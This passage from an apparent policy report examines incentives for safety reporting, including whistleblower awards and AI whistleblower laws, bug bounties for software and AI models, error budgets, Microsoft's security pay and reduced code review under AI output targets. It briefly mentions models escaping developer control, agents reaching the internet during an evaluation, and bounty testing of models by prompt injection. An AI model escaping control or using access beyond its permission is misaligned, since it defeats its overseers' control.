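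Legal 500 reports that the SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in 2026, down from 583 in 2024, and that the money it ordered companies and individuals to pay fell from $8.2 billion to about $1.1 billion. Even if the SEC collected the full $1.1 billion and every case qualified for the maximum award of 30%, whistleblowers would share about $330 million. Congress hasn't changed the award percentages, but a potential whistleblower can expect less when the SEC brings fewer cases.

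Tying awards to penalties also rewards people more for reporting harm than for preventing it. An engineer who warns the authorities before a dangerous release may prevent both the accident and the fine that would have funded her award.

### How companies behave after an allegation

A whistleblower's report could make a company behave better even if the authorities never fine it. *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax* (Wilde, 2017) compared companies whose employees had complained to the government of retaliation with similar firms that had no known complaint. The sample was 317 large listed firms with complaints from 2003 to 2010, according to Newswise's *Whistleblowers make a difference*. The firms with complaints had fewer accounting irregularities and became less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the difference lasted at least two years.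 Wilde's explanation is that managers expect closer scrutiny from regulators after a complaint.

The comparison group helps rule out changes that affected all companies, such as new accounting rules. But companies don't receive complaints at random. POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct* reports that Wilde's firms were already significantly more likely to misreport their finances before the allegation. A company at its worst tends to improve anyway, perhaps because it replaces its finance director or its auditors become suspicious. The complaints probably contributed to the improvement, but it is unclear how much.

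Research by Heemin Lee on companies covered by state whistleblower award laws or the SEC's programme found that such schemes can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school. If so, counting the cases that whistleblowers bring understates the value of awards, because it leaves out frauds that managers decided not to risk. Awards would deter misconduct at AI companies only if the companies expected a regulator to act on employees' reports.

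### Company hotlines

Many companies run a hotline, by phone or online, where staff can report misconduct. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American firms. They counted a hotline as more active if more employees used it, reports contained more information and managers followed up more often (Ethical Systems, *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*). Companies with more active hotlines had 6.9 percent fewer material lawsuits over three years than similar companies with less active ones, according to NAVEX (2022), the hotline vendor that supplied the data.

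As with Edmondson's nursing units, a high number of reports can be a good sign. But comparing similar companies is a weaker test than Dey and colleagues' because no outside event caused some companies to use their hotlines more, and NAVEX itself describes the finding as a correlation. A well-run company may have both an active hotline and few lawsuits because its managers listen to staff. The measure of activity also includes managers' follow-up, so the result can't show that collecting more reports would help a company that ignores them.

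Some hotlines don't work. Dey and colleagues cite research by Soltes in which 20 percent of 250 firms had obstacles to reporting, such as a wrong phone number or a broken website. A company can easily find such faults by submitting a test report every few months. In the False Claims Act cases, employees who complained internally usually went to their supervisor or to top management, and only 2 to 4 percent used a hotline. This figure probably understates hotline use, because employees whose complaints the company resolved through a hotline would have had less reason to sue.

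### The law for AI employees in December 2026

No law written for AI workers pays an award. An AI engineer can claim an award from the SEC only if her company broke securities law, for instance by telling investors it had run safety tests when it hadn't. She could use the False Claims Act if the company had sold a model to a government agency on false assurances. Otherwise she has to rely on protection from retaliation, which depends on where she works.

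| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | New York Labor Law, section 740 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Applies to AI Act breaches since August 2026 | In force | Not yet law |
| Who is covered | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff | Employees, former employees and contractors | Employees, former employees and contractors |
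| What they can report | Breaches of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk | Breaches of the AI Act | Any breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Breaches of federal law involving AI, security lapses that could let a foreign entity obtain the technology, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger |
| Where reports may go | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate | The company or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | A supervisor or a public body | Federal regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a manager |
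| Retaliation barred | Any retaliation, and rules or contracts that prevent reports | Any retaliation, including dismissal, demotion and unfair reviews | Dismissal, demotion, threats and other penalties | Dismissal, demotion, threats, blacklisting and harassment |
| Award | None | None required | None | None |

SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also contribute in one of the ways the law lists, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must run an internal channel for anonymous reports and update the reporter every month on their response, which should at least make an ignored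 report obvious. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover many engineers, because managing the risks the law addresses isn't their job. A product engineer who notices something alarming in a test log might not qualify. An older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to a manager or an authority. It would protect her if she reported a violation of SB 53 itself, but not if she reported something dangerous but legal.

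The EU directive covers far more people. Companies with at least 50 workers must provide an internal channel, but workers may go straight to the authorities. They may go public if the authorities fail to act in time or if the danger is imminent. Employers who punish someone after a report must prove they had another reason. However, the directive takes effect through the national laws of EU members, so it offers little to an engineer employed in San Francisco.

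New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but it has no whistleblower section, so AI workers in New York depend on the state's general labour law. Under that law, employees are usually expected to try to alert their employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent danger.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would give workers across the United States similar rights, including reinstatement and double back pay, and would bar employers from using contracts to make staff waive those rights.

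### When a dangerous practice breaks no law

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. If a developer's framework promises four weeks of red-teaming for a new agent, cutting that to one week to launch on time is a breach. No law sets a minimum number of weeks, and being bound by their own frameworks gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague.

If the framework doesn't mention four weeks of testing, a safety engineer in California has to rely on the provision about catastrophic risk, which requires reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial and could reach the scale the law describes. But the missing three weeks of tests might have been her only way to find out. The OpenAI testers who felt that GPT‑4o was slightly off would have had even less evidence. An engineer in this position will most likely need a company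 policy that protects honest concerns even if they turn out to be wrong.

European workers have a better argument because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the directive counts conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule as a breach. New York's labour law and the US bill go further, since both cover dangers that involve no breach and neither sets a minimum number of casualties. But an engineer would still have to describe a substantial and specific danger, which is hard to do with a model that nobody has tested properly.

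Copying the SEC's award programme wouldn't fill this gap, because a lawful practice leads to no fine and therefore no award. Some reports of illegal conduct would also earn nothing. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the penalty for a single violation would never pass the SEC's threshold for an award. A legislature that wanted to pay for early warnings would have to offer a set sum for a confirmed danger, regardless of any fine. It would also need engineers with no stake in the company to decide which warnings were sound, since no court would have ruled on them.

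## Bounties for finding flaws in software and AI models

Software companies have for years paid outsiders set sums for finding confirmed flaws. A bounty doesn't require a lawsuit or misconduct, and the finder usually has no job at the company to lose.

### From the report to the repair

A company that offers bounties first publishes rules of scope, which list the products outsiders may attack, the kinds of flaw it will pay for and the most it will pay for each. The rules also reassure people who fear being sued for probing someone else's systems. *Hacking for good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) cites a survey of 1,698 leading users of HackerOne, a firm that runs bounty programmes for other companies. Nearly a quarter had kept a flaw to themselves because the company affected had no policy that protected them. A company can promise not to sue at very little cost, even if it pays no bounties.

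The finder then sends a report explaining the flaw. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google handles these reports. Google's security engineers judge whether the flaw is real and how much damage it could do, and most reports stop at this stage. The engineers pass real flaws to the product team and merge reports of flaws with the same underlying cause. Google's reviewers set the reward, paying more for a good report and less if the flaw is hard to exploit.

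After a flaw is reported, the product team still has to write, test and release a repair, but the bounty doesn't reward that work. The finder's reward depends on the flaw and the report, so she earns the same whether the repair takes a day or a year. Bounty hunters do have an indirect interest in fast repairs, because only the first finder gets paid and others can waste weeks rediscovering a flaw that is still open. This should draw them to companies that make repairs quickly, but Sridhar and Ng found no clear effect of repair time on the number of valid reports.

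### Bounties compared with hired staff

*An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) covers three years of bounties for two web browsers. Google spent about $580,000 on 501 bounties for Chrome, and Mozilla spent about $570,000 on 190 for Firefox, so each programme cost less than $200,000 a year. The flaws found through bounties made up 28 percent of the vulnerabilities patched in Chrome and 24 percent of those patched in Firefox. According to SecurityWeek, the study found bounties to be between two and hundreds of times more cost-effective than hiring experts to look for flaws.

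Bounties are cheap partly because the searchers bear the risk of finding nothing. A company pays only those who find flaws, whereas it pays employees a salary either way. Finifter and colleagues found that most recipients had earned only one reward and that bounty hunting typically paid less than a full-time job.

Such comparisons can also leave out costs. Sridhar and Ng cite an analysis that put the average cost of a programme at $85,000 a year, but it excluded platform fees and the staff time spent sorting reports. Hired staff can also repair the flaws they find, and they can inspect an AI model months before outsiders have access. Wang and colleagues add that nobody knows how many of the flaws for which Google paid bounties would have been found by its own engineers anyway. Bounties seem to be a good supplement to an internal team, but not a good replacement.

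### Do higher rewards find more flaws?

Sridhar and Ng, the latter a HackerOne employee, analysed more than 50,000 valid reports from 2014 to 2020 and estimated an elasticity between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning that a company that raised its bounties by 10 percent could expect only 1 to 2 percent more valid reports. They concluded that many finders care more about experience, reputation or doing good than about money. They also thought their estimate was probably too low, because they had no measure of how serious each flaw was.

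Google's programme offers a better test. In July 2024 it roughly tripled its top reward, from $31,337 to $101,010, and left the rewards for the least important systems alone. Wang and colleagues, most of them at Google, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it:

| Type of flaw | Found per month, before | Found per month, after | Average reward, before | Average reward, after | Elasticity |
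|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 | 0.21 |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | $2,292 | $7,558 | 0.24 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 4.7 | $5,064 | $13,017 | 1.34 |

The figure for all flaws is close to Sridhar and Ng's. Google's monthly bill rose from about $53,000 to $202,000, so each of the 13 extra flaws cost about $11,500. That price is easier to justify because some of the flaws were in Google's most important systems, where finders had reported about one flaw every three months before the bounty increase and reported more than three a month after it. The elasticity for those systems was 7.24, but with so few flaws the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 32.

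The increase didn't attract more newcomers, but a few of those who joined were unusually productive, and experienced finders turned to more valuable targets. Some of the newcomers may have left other companies' programmes, which would mean that part of Google's gain came at those companies' expense.

Two Google programmes that kept their old rewards showed no significant change, which suggests that the money caused the shift towards important flaws. Whether it also increased the total is less clear. Google launched a separate bounty programme for its cloud products in October 2024, and excluding those products, the total didn't rise. Google's reviewers also decide which reports are exceptional, and they may have graded differently once the rewards changed. Still, a company with a fixed budget should probably put any extra money into its highest rewards and keep the small ones as they are.

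### The flood of reports at curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data, used in devices from phones to cars. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, explains why he closed a bounty programme he considered a success. It paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities from April 2019 to January 2026. For years more than 15 percent of the reports described a real vulnerability, but in 2025 the share fell below 5 percent. Many people were sending in long, convincing reports, written by AI tools, about flaws that didn't exist.

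Even a bounty program that pays only for real flaws, as Curl's did, rewards people for sending many reports when each one takes almost no effort to write. Suppose a sender spends five minutes with a chatbot on a report that has a 1 percent chance of earning $500. He makes $5 per report on average, or $60 an hour, even though nearly all his reports are worthless.

Stenberg wrote in 2025 that checking each bug bounty report occupied three or four of the seven members of curl's security team, for between half an hour and three hours each. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl. If three people spend half an hour on every report, they spend a combined 10 hours for each real vulnerability when 15 percent of reports are valid, and 30 hours when 5 percent are.

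Stenberg tried milder measures first. According to LWN, he made reporters declare whether they had used AI, which worked for three or four reports until people stopped admitting it. He also banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Others suggested an entrance fee. A $20 deposit, returned only for a valid report, would turn the chatbot user's average gain of $5 into a loss of about $15, while barely reducing the average gain of someone with an even chance of earning $500. Stenberg rejected the idea because international payments are a burden to manage and a fee would put off some people with genuine findings.

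The bounty can't have been the only cause, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties and saw no meaningful rise in reports over the same year. After the bounty closed, reports fell sharply at first, but Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that they were arriving at about double the 2025 rate, even without payment. Nearly all of them involved AI, yet the share that described real vulnerabilities had returned to 15 or 16 percent.

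Removing the money may have driven away people who submitted weak reports in the hope of a payout. But AI tools improved in the same months, and curl also changed its reporting platform twice, so nobody can say how much each change contributed. The episode shows that a widely used project can get plenty of good reports without paying for them. A small AI company with few users may not attract the same interest.

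### Paying for repair as well as discovery

The better reports created a heavy workload. In *The pressure*, a later post, Stenberg says he was spending nearly all his working days confirming flaws, writing patches and drafting public warnings, and that his wife had begun to worry about his hours. Curl was getting more than one report a day and was on course to publish at least 60 vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with about 12 a year shortly before. None of the recent vulnerabilities was severe, but each still needed a fix. Stenberg asked companies that depend on curl to pay for more developers.

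The Internet Bug Bounty, an industry fund that had paid for curl's rewards, had the same imbalance. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* reports that 80 percent of the fund's payouts had gone to finding flaws and 20 percent to fixing them. The fund stopped accepting submissions in 2026, and HackerOne said the balance had to change now that AI makes flaws easier to find. Node.js then had to suspend its own bounty, as it explained in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

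*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) predicts that bounty programmes will pay less for suspected flaws and more for reports that save the repair team work. It cites Google's recent changes to its Android and Chrome rewards as an early sign. A company could, for instance, pay $600 for a valid report and another $400 if the finder supplies a working patch or a test that fails until the flaw is fixed. The company shouldn't hold back the $400 until it releases its own repair, because the finder would then lose money through delays she can't control. If it wants to pay for faster repairs, it should pay the people who make them.

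### Why flaws in AI models are harder to price

AI companies have adopted bounties too. Wang and colleagues list Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies with new programmes, including one Anthropic announced in 2025 to test its safety defences. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* counts 1,121 programmes that covered AI or received a valid AI report in the year to June 2025, up 270 percent. Valid AI reports rose by 210 percent. About 65 percent of the increase concerned security, such as prompt injection, and the rest concerned safety, such as unethical uses of a model. HackerOne sells bounty programmes, so it has an interest in showing growth. The number of valid reports also doesn't measure how many flaws were fixed.

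A security flaw in an AI product can look much like an ordinary software bug. If an outsider can make an email assistant reveal a stranger's messages, the product is clearly flawed. A safety flaw is harder to define. A model's explanation of how a poison works could help a nursing student or a murderer, and the same information may be in textbooks. If a bounty program pays for "harmful output", reviewers will face many borderline reports and disputes over rejections.

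A company can avoid those arguments by narrowing what it pays for. It might write ten dangerous questions that its model must refuse and pay the first person who gets all ten answered with a single method. Reviewers can easily judge whether someone has succeeded, but the bounty will reveal only failures the company has already imagined. It would not have paid the OpenAI testers who felt that GPT‑4o was slightly off, for example.

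Flaws in AI models are also harder to reproduce than software bugs. A bug usually appears whenever someone repeats the right steps, but a model can respond differently to the same words. If an attack works one time in ten, a reviewer who tries it ten times has a 35 percent chance of never seeing it work and wrongly rejecting the report. To be 95 percent sure of seeing it at least once, she needs 29 attempts, and she may have to start again if the company updates the model before she finishes. The rules should therefore specify how often an attack must work and on which version of the model.

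It is also harder to tell who first reported a flaw in a model than in ordinary software. Google's engineers can often trace two reports to one fault in the code and treat them as a single bug, but a model has no faulty line of code to find. Two attacks in different words may exploit the same weakness or two separate ones, and sometimes the only way to find out is to fix the first and see whether the second still works. If the company pays for every rewording, people will submit rewordings, but if it pays only for the first report, later finders may suspect it of calling their work a duplicate to save money.

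Fixing a reported flaw may be the hardest part. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) notes that safety flaws in models take a lot of time and resources to research, and that the fixes are often not straightforward or easy to implement. A team can block the reported prompt overnight and close the report, but a slightly different prompt still gets through. Retraining the model may remove the weakness more thoroughly but can change its behaviour elsewhere. A developer that has released the model for anyone to download can't make users switch to the repaired version, and people who want to exploit the flaw have good reason to keep the old one.

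A team can therefore rarely declare a model flaw fixed as it can a software bug. It would do better to measure how often new variations of the attack succeed before and after the repair. If 60 in 100 worked before and 5 in 100 work now, the repair has achieved a lot, but the remaining 5 are still worth paying bounties for. The company could also base the finder's reward on how widely the attack works, paying more for a method that succeeds across many requests than for a sentence that happens to work once.

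### Public testing competitions

In a testing competition, many people attack the same systems for a fixed period and share a prize fund. The sponsor knows the maximum cost in advance, and the developers get many testers at once, which an open-ended bounty may never attract. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has helped run a large competition for AI agents.

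Competition organisers can also measure how often attacks succeed, because they can log every attempt. A company that offers bounties doesn't learn how many attempts failed, because people send in a report only when they think an attack has worked. If attackers in a competition succeed in 300 of 10,000 attempts against one agent and 30 of 10,000 against another, the second is probably much harder to attack. The comparison is fair only if equally skilled people tried equally hard against both, so organisers should hide which company made each agent.

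The scoring can cause the same problem with volume that curl had. Suppose a $100,000 fund is divided according to the number of successful attacks. One participant uses a single trick 90 times, while ten others each exploit a different weakness once. He gets $90,000 and they get $1,000 each, even though together they show the developers ten times as many weaknesses. Paying only for the first example of each kind of attack would serve the developers better, but the judges would then face the same disputes over duplicates that arise in bounties.

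A competition also ends, so its results cover only the versions that people attacked. A developer that wants to know whether its repairs worked has to let attackers try again on the new model.

### Bounties for a company's own engineers

An AI company's engineers can read its code and test logs, and try out models before release, so they could probably find many flaws faster than outsiders. The evidence from software is little help in judging whether paying them would work, because Wang and colleagues define bug bounties as programmes for external participants, who didn't write the code in which they report flaws.

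An engineer who can claim a bounty for faults in her own work may profit from carelessness. Suppose her company pays staff $1,000 for each fault they find. A careful review of her work would take $200 worth of effort and prevent a fault, while finding the fault later would take $100 worth. Even with a 50% chance that a colleague finds it first, she nets $400 on average by skipping the review and looking for the fault afterwards. Payments for warnings have the same drawback in Levitt and Snyder's model.

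Bounties may lead engineers to put less care into checks they will later be paid to repeat, or to keep a suspicion to themselves until they have enough evidence to claim the money. Colleagues may stop discussing odd results over lunch if whoever files the report first gets $1,000. These harms are more likely than sabotage, since few engineers would plant a fault and the code history would make doing so risky.

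To avoid rewarding engineers for leaving flaws in their own code, a company can pay bounties only for flaws in work the finder neither wrote nor reviewed. An engineer on the search product could then earn a bounty for a flaw in the coding agent, but not for one in her own code. Two friends on different teams could still tell each other about flaws in their own work, so the company should keep the bounties modest. Engineers also need a reason to report their own mistakes, and protection from blame is more suitable for this than money.

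The company should also exclude from its bounties anyone whose job is to find flaws. Otherwise, it will pay them twice and encourage them to look for the flaws that are quickest to claim. They would gain more from promotion criteria that give credit for well-documented investigations, including false alarms.

### Prizes for safety research

Some safety problems need a new method rather than another list of flaws, and a sponsor can offer a large prize for inventing one. A prize is attractive when nobody knows who is likely to succeed, because the sponsor doesn't have to pick a team in advance and an unknown researcher can win. If everyone fails, the sponsor keeps the prize money.

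Researchers who compete for a prize bear the risk. If 50 equally good teams compete for $1 million, each wins $20,000 on average. A team that needs $100,000 of computing time will enter only if it already has the money or wanted to do the work anyway. Prizes therefore favour people at rich institutions, and they give competitors a reason to hide partial results that others could build on.

The sponsor also has to say in advance what would count as a solution. That is possible for a narrow goal, such as detecting a certain kind of attack in a hidden set of examples. For a goal like making a model honest, entrants would aim at whatever test the judges chose, and the winner might only have found a way to pass it. Grants suit such work better because they pay for the attempt. Google's bounty programme combines the two approaches. According to Sridhar and Ng, it pays established finders a retainer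 and adds bonuses for what they find.

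## Release rules, output targets and pay in software and AI teams

Unlike bounty hunters, who choose what to look for and when to stop, a company's own engineers work to a schedule, and someone regularly has to decide whether to release a feature or test it further. Companies that run large online services make this decision so often that some have agreed on a rule for it in advance. Other companies consider security when they set pay and review performance. Many now also set targets for output or for using AI tools, and these targets can conflict with careful testing.

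### How an error budget works

*Introduction*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability engineering, describes a common conflict between the developers who write features and the operations staff who keep a service running. The two groups disagree about how much risk to take because developers get credit for launches, while operations staff get called out at night when a launch breaks something.

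An error budget gives both groups the same number to watch. If a service should be available 99.9 percent of the time, it may fail for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in thirty days. O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* explains that a team may use those minutes for anything it wants, as long as it doesn't exceed them. TechBeacon's *SRE in practice* describes the penalty for missing the month's target, which is that the team stops deploying new features and works on reliability instead.

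If a faulty release breaks the service for 30 minutes, it uses up most of the month's budget when every user gets it at once, but only the equivalent of 0.3 minutes when the team first gives it to 1 percent of users. This gives developers who want frequent launches a selfish reason to build gradual rollouts, better tests and a quick way to undo a release. In the multitask model, reliability work then complements feature work instead of competing with it.

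Reliability engineers also have less reason to resist every launch, because they no longer aim for zero outages. Google's *Embracing Risk* argues that past a certain point, more reliability makes a service worse for its users, because it delays new features and raises costs, and someone on a patchy phone network can't tell the difference. A team that finishes every month with 40 minutes of allowed downtime unused is probably too cautious.

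An error budget is harder to cheat than an injury bonus because software counts the failed minutes, so no one has to report them. The two sides also agree on the limit before they know which launch it will delay. But managers still have to enforce it. TechBeacon says the rule needs discipline from the software team and the product owner. A product owner who expects a promotion for the launch may ask for an exception.

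Much of the case for error budgets comes from companies that use them. Their reasoning is convincing, but a comparison of similar teams with and without a budget would be better evidence.

### Error budgets for AI systems

An error budget could work well for AI failures that are frequent and easy to count. Suppose an agent handles 2 million tasks a month, and its developer sets a limit of 1 permission violation per 10,000 tasks, or 200 a month. A monitoring program counts the violations, and the 201st stops the launch of new agent features until the rate falls. The team would have good reason to fix the most common causes first and to try each new version on a small share of tasks.

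The method fails for rare catastrophes. No company could defend a monthly allowance of break-ins at other companies, and counting them would be a very poor way to measure the risk. The count would be zero in almost every month, even for a careless team, and would rise only after the harm had happened.

Testing can't easily fill this gap. If a model completes *n* independent trials without a failure, an engineer can be 95 percent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in a million, she would need about 3 million failure-free trials that resemble real use. Even that wouldn't protect against attackers, because an attacker who finds the one request in a million that works can send it repeatedly.

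A developer could instead set a budget for smaller events that tend to come before a disaster, such as attempts to reach a network the task doesn't need. This helps only if the small and large events have the same causes, which wasn't true of slips and explosions at BP's refineries. For the most serious events the budget could be zero, so a single confirmed case would stop releases. The OpenAI staff who let an evaluation continue after agents had reached the internet had to decide on the spot, which a written rule might have made unnecessary.

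A budget of zero violations, like a bonus for an injury-free year, gives people a reason to undercount. An engineer on the product team who has to decide whether an odd log entry was a real violation knows that her answer could stop the launch. People outside the team should therefore classify the events.

### Blameless reviews of failures

A team can use an error budget to decide when to stop releases, but it still has to find out what went wrong. In a blameless review, the people involved write down what happened and what each of them knew at the time. They then list the causes and give every repair an owner and a deadline.

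Suppose an engineer mistypes a command and deletes a week of test logs. If her manager reprimands her, her colleagues will type more carefully but will also be less likely to admit the next mistake. In a blameless review, the team would ask why the tool deleted the logs without requiring confirmation or keeping a copy. Fixing the tool would protect the logs from everyone's typing errors.

Much of the support for blameless reviews comes from outside software. Evidence from Danish air traffic control and Edmondson's nursing units gives good reason to expect that they will bring out more information, but less reason to expect that they will reduce failures. Software companies that run good reviews probably also have good tests and experienced staff, so a simple comparison between companies wouldn't show whether the reviews themselves prevent failures.

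The engineers who would make the repairs are also needed for the next feature. An error budget can help, because a team that has used up its error budget can't launch anything and has time for repairs. A harder problem is that the promise covers only the review. A manager who attended it may still remember who deleted the logs when deciding on that engineer's promotion months later. A company could counter this by giving engineers credit in performance reviews for reporting their own mistakes early and fully.

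### Microsoft's security reviews and bonuses

Microsoft has tried to change pay and performance reviews directly. GeekWire reported that Chinese hackers were believed to have got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including senior US officials, at 22 organisations in May and June 2023. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had reached its executives' email, and later said they had also reached some of its source code. In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said all senior leaders should be held accountable for fixing it.

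Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, responded with a memo to staff, *Prioritizing security above all else* (2024). It made security a factor in hiring and rewards and tied part of senior leaders' pay to progress on the company's security plans and milestones. Nadella told employees to "do security" when they had to choose between it and another priority, even if that delayed a feature.

In August 2024 Microsoft extended the policy to all employees. Each employee now sets a "Security Core Priority" and discusses progress with a manager, usually two or three times a year. Some elements of the priority are the same for all staff, and employees can add others that suit their jobs. GeekWire notes that these reviews affect bonuses but that Microsoft didn't specify by how much. Verdict's *Microsoft links security accountability to employee promotion according to internal memo* reports that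 employees who aren't proactive on security may miss promotions and pay rises.

When pay depends on progress on a plan rather than on a low number of breaches, nobody loses money by disclosing a breach. But a plan can contain easy milestones, and employees who help to write their own goals have reason to choose ones they are sure to meet. The memo says the priority is not a "check-the-box compliance exercise", but many people will probably treat it as one because every employee, from lawyers to chip designers, must have an entry on it in their review.

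Microsoft first counted security towards executives' bonuses in the fiscal year that ended in June 2025. According to Fintool's *Satya Nadella*, a page on a financial data site, 70 percent of Nadella's cash bonus depended on financial results and 30 percent on operational results, of which security was one of three parts. GeekWire reports that he scored 117 percent of target on the financial part and 151.67 percent on the operational part. With a target of $7.5 million, these weights and scores give a bonus of $9.56 million, the amount he received.

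If the three operational parts had equal weight and equal scores, a zero for security would have cost him about $1.1 million, or 12 percent of the bonus. That is a larger share than many employees risk on any one goal, but small for a company that puts security "above all else". As at Boeing, good financial results could easily make up for the loss.

Microsoft has since said that every employee's review now includes the security priority and that 50,000 employees have taken part in its security academy, according to Computer Weekly's *Secure Future Initiative reveals Microsoft staff focus*. These figures count training and paperwork. They don't measure whether engineers now delay more releases to fix weaknesses, or whether attackers find it harder to get in. An outside team could test whether break-ins have become harder by attacking comparable products every year and publishing how often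 it succeeds. Even a clear improvement would be hard to attribute to pay, because Microsoft also put security officers in its product groups and reorganised much of its engineering work.

### Pay at AI companies

As of late 2026, no frontier developer is publicly known to tie pay, bonuses or promotion to AI safety. Microsoft also develops AI models, but its rule covers the security of its products and systems in general. Private companies rarely publish their bonus rules, so some developers may well have an undisclosed scheme of this kind.

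Anthropic disclosed its executives' pay in unusual detail when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026. *Anthropic spent $2.75 million guarding Dario Amodei last year* (Lin, 2026) puts the chief executive's reported pay for 2025 at $17.96 million, of which $654,167 was salary and most of the rest was shares and options. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that the 2025 share awards vest over time and also require the share sale to get under way. The article describes a clawback policy that lets Anthropic recover pay after a financial restatement (a correction to published accounts), but it mentions no safety condition.

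These awards give executives a stake in frequent launches as well as in avoiding a disaster. According to Anthropic's draft prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, new releases drive usage and revenue, and the company needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of them to stay competitive.

At the end of 2025, Amodei held unvested share awards worth about $30.3 million. A company with that much unvested equity and an existing clawback policy could require executives to forfeit some of their awards if they conceal a failed safety test. This rule would be much easier to administer than a bonus for a good safety record, because the company would have to prove a single act instead of scoring safety every year.

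The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 doesn't address pay either. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists its four commitments: internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee the work. Such a committee could ask for safety conditions in executive pay, but the accord doesn't require it to.

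### A target of twice as many code changes

Targets for output are much easier to find than targets for safety. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed code change that colleagues can review before it is merged into the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

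| Measure | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its target in the tenth month. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that engineers weren't splitting the same work into smaller pieces, the most obvious way to cheat. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. He and colleagues concluded that most of the increase was real work, although they couldn't measure how much the added code was worth.

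Human review suffered instead. The company's pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. For every 100 pull requests at the start, about 11 had no human review. By the end there were 310, and about 99 of them had none. Reviewers did more than before, with the number of pull requests that had a written human comment rising from about 39 to 65, but they couldn't keep up with the growth.

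This doesn't seem to have caused a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures miss outages, undetected defects and code that later proves hard to maintain, as He and colleagues point out. An AI company has particular reason to worry about undetected defects. If a change to a testing program accidentally switches off a safety check, nothing breaks, so nobody has a reason to undo the change.

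The result fits the multitask model, but the target may not have caused it. Output rose only about 10 percent at the announcement, and most of the later gain came as each developer started using AI and then used it more. Engineers who never adopted the tools faced the same target. Late in the study, the company also let AI tools approve some changes. Review might have declined at any company where AI wrote most of the code, with or without a target. The target made this easier to overlook, because a count of merged pull requests goes up whether or not anyone has read them.

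He and colleagues treat the productivity gain as an upper bound, because the company was keen on AI and did not limit spending on the tools. Two other studies suggest that the decline in review is not limited to this company. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, reports that most pull requests written by people working with AI closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, including 179 prominent AI developers. Human reviewers checked about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI throughout the period. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with a trace of AI.

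That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted contributors more equally, so a few prolific people may account for much of it. Review was rarest for the group the study calls "fleet operators", falling below 30 percent. But reviewers had checked only about half of this group's work even before coding agents came into use. Among projects active throughout, the rate fell to 40 percent. The decline is therefore probably real but smaller than a comparison with the 80 percent figure suggests.

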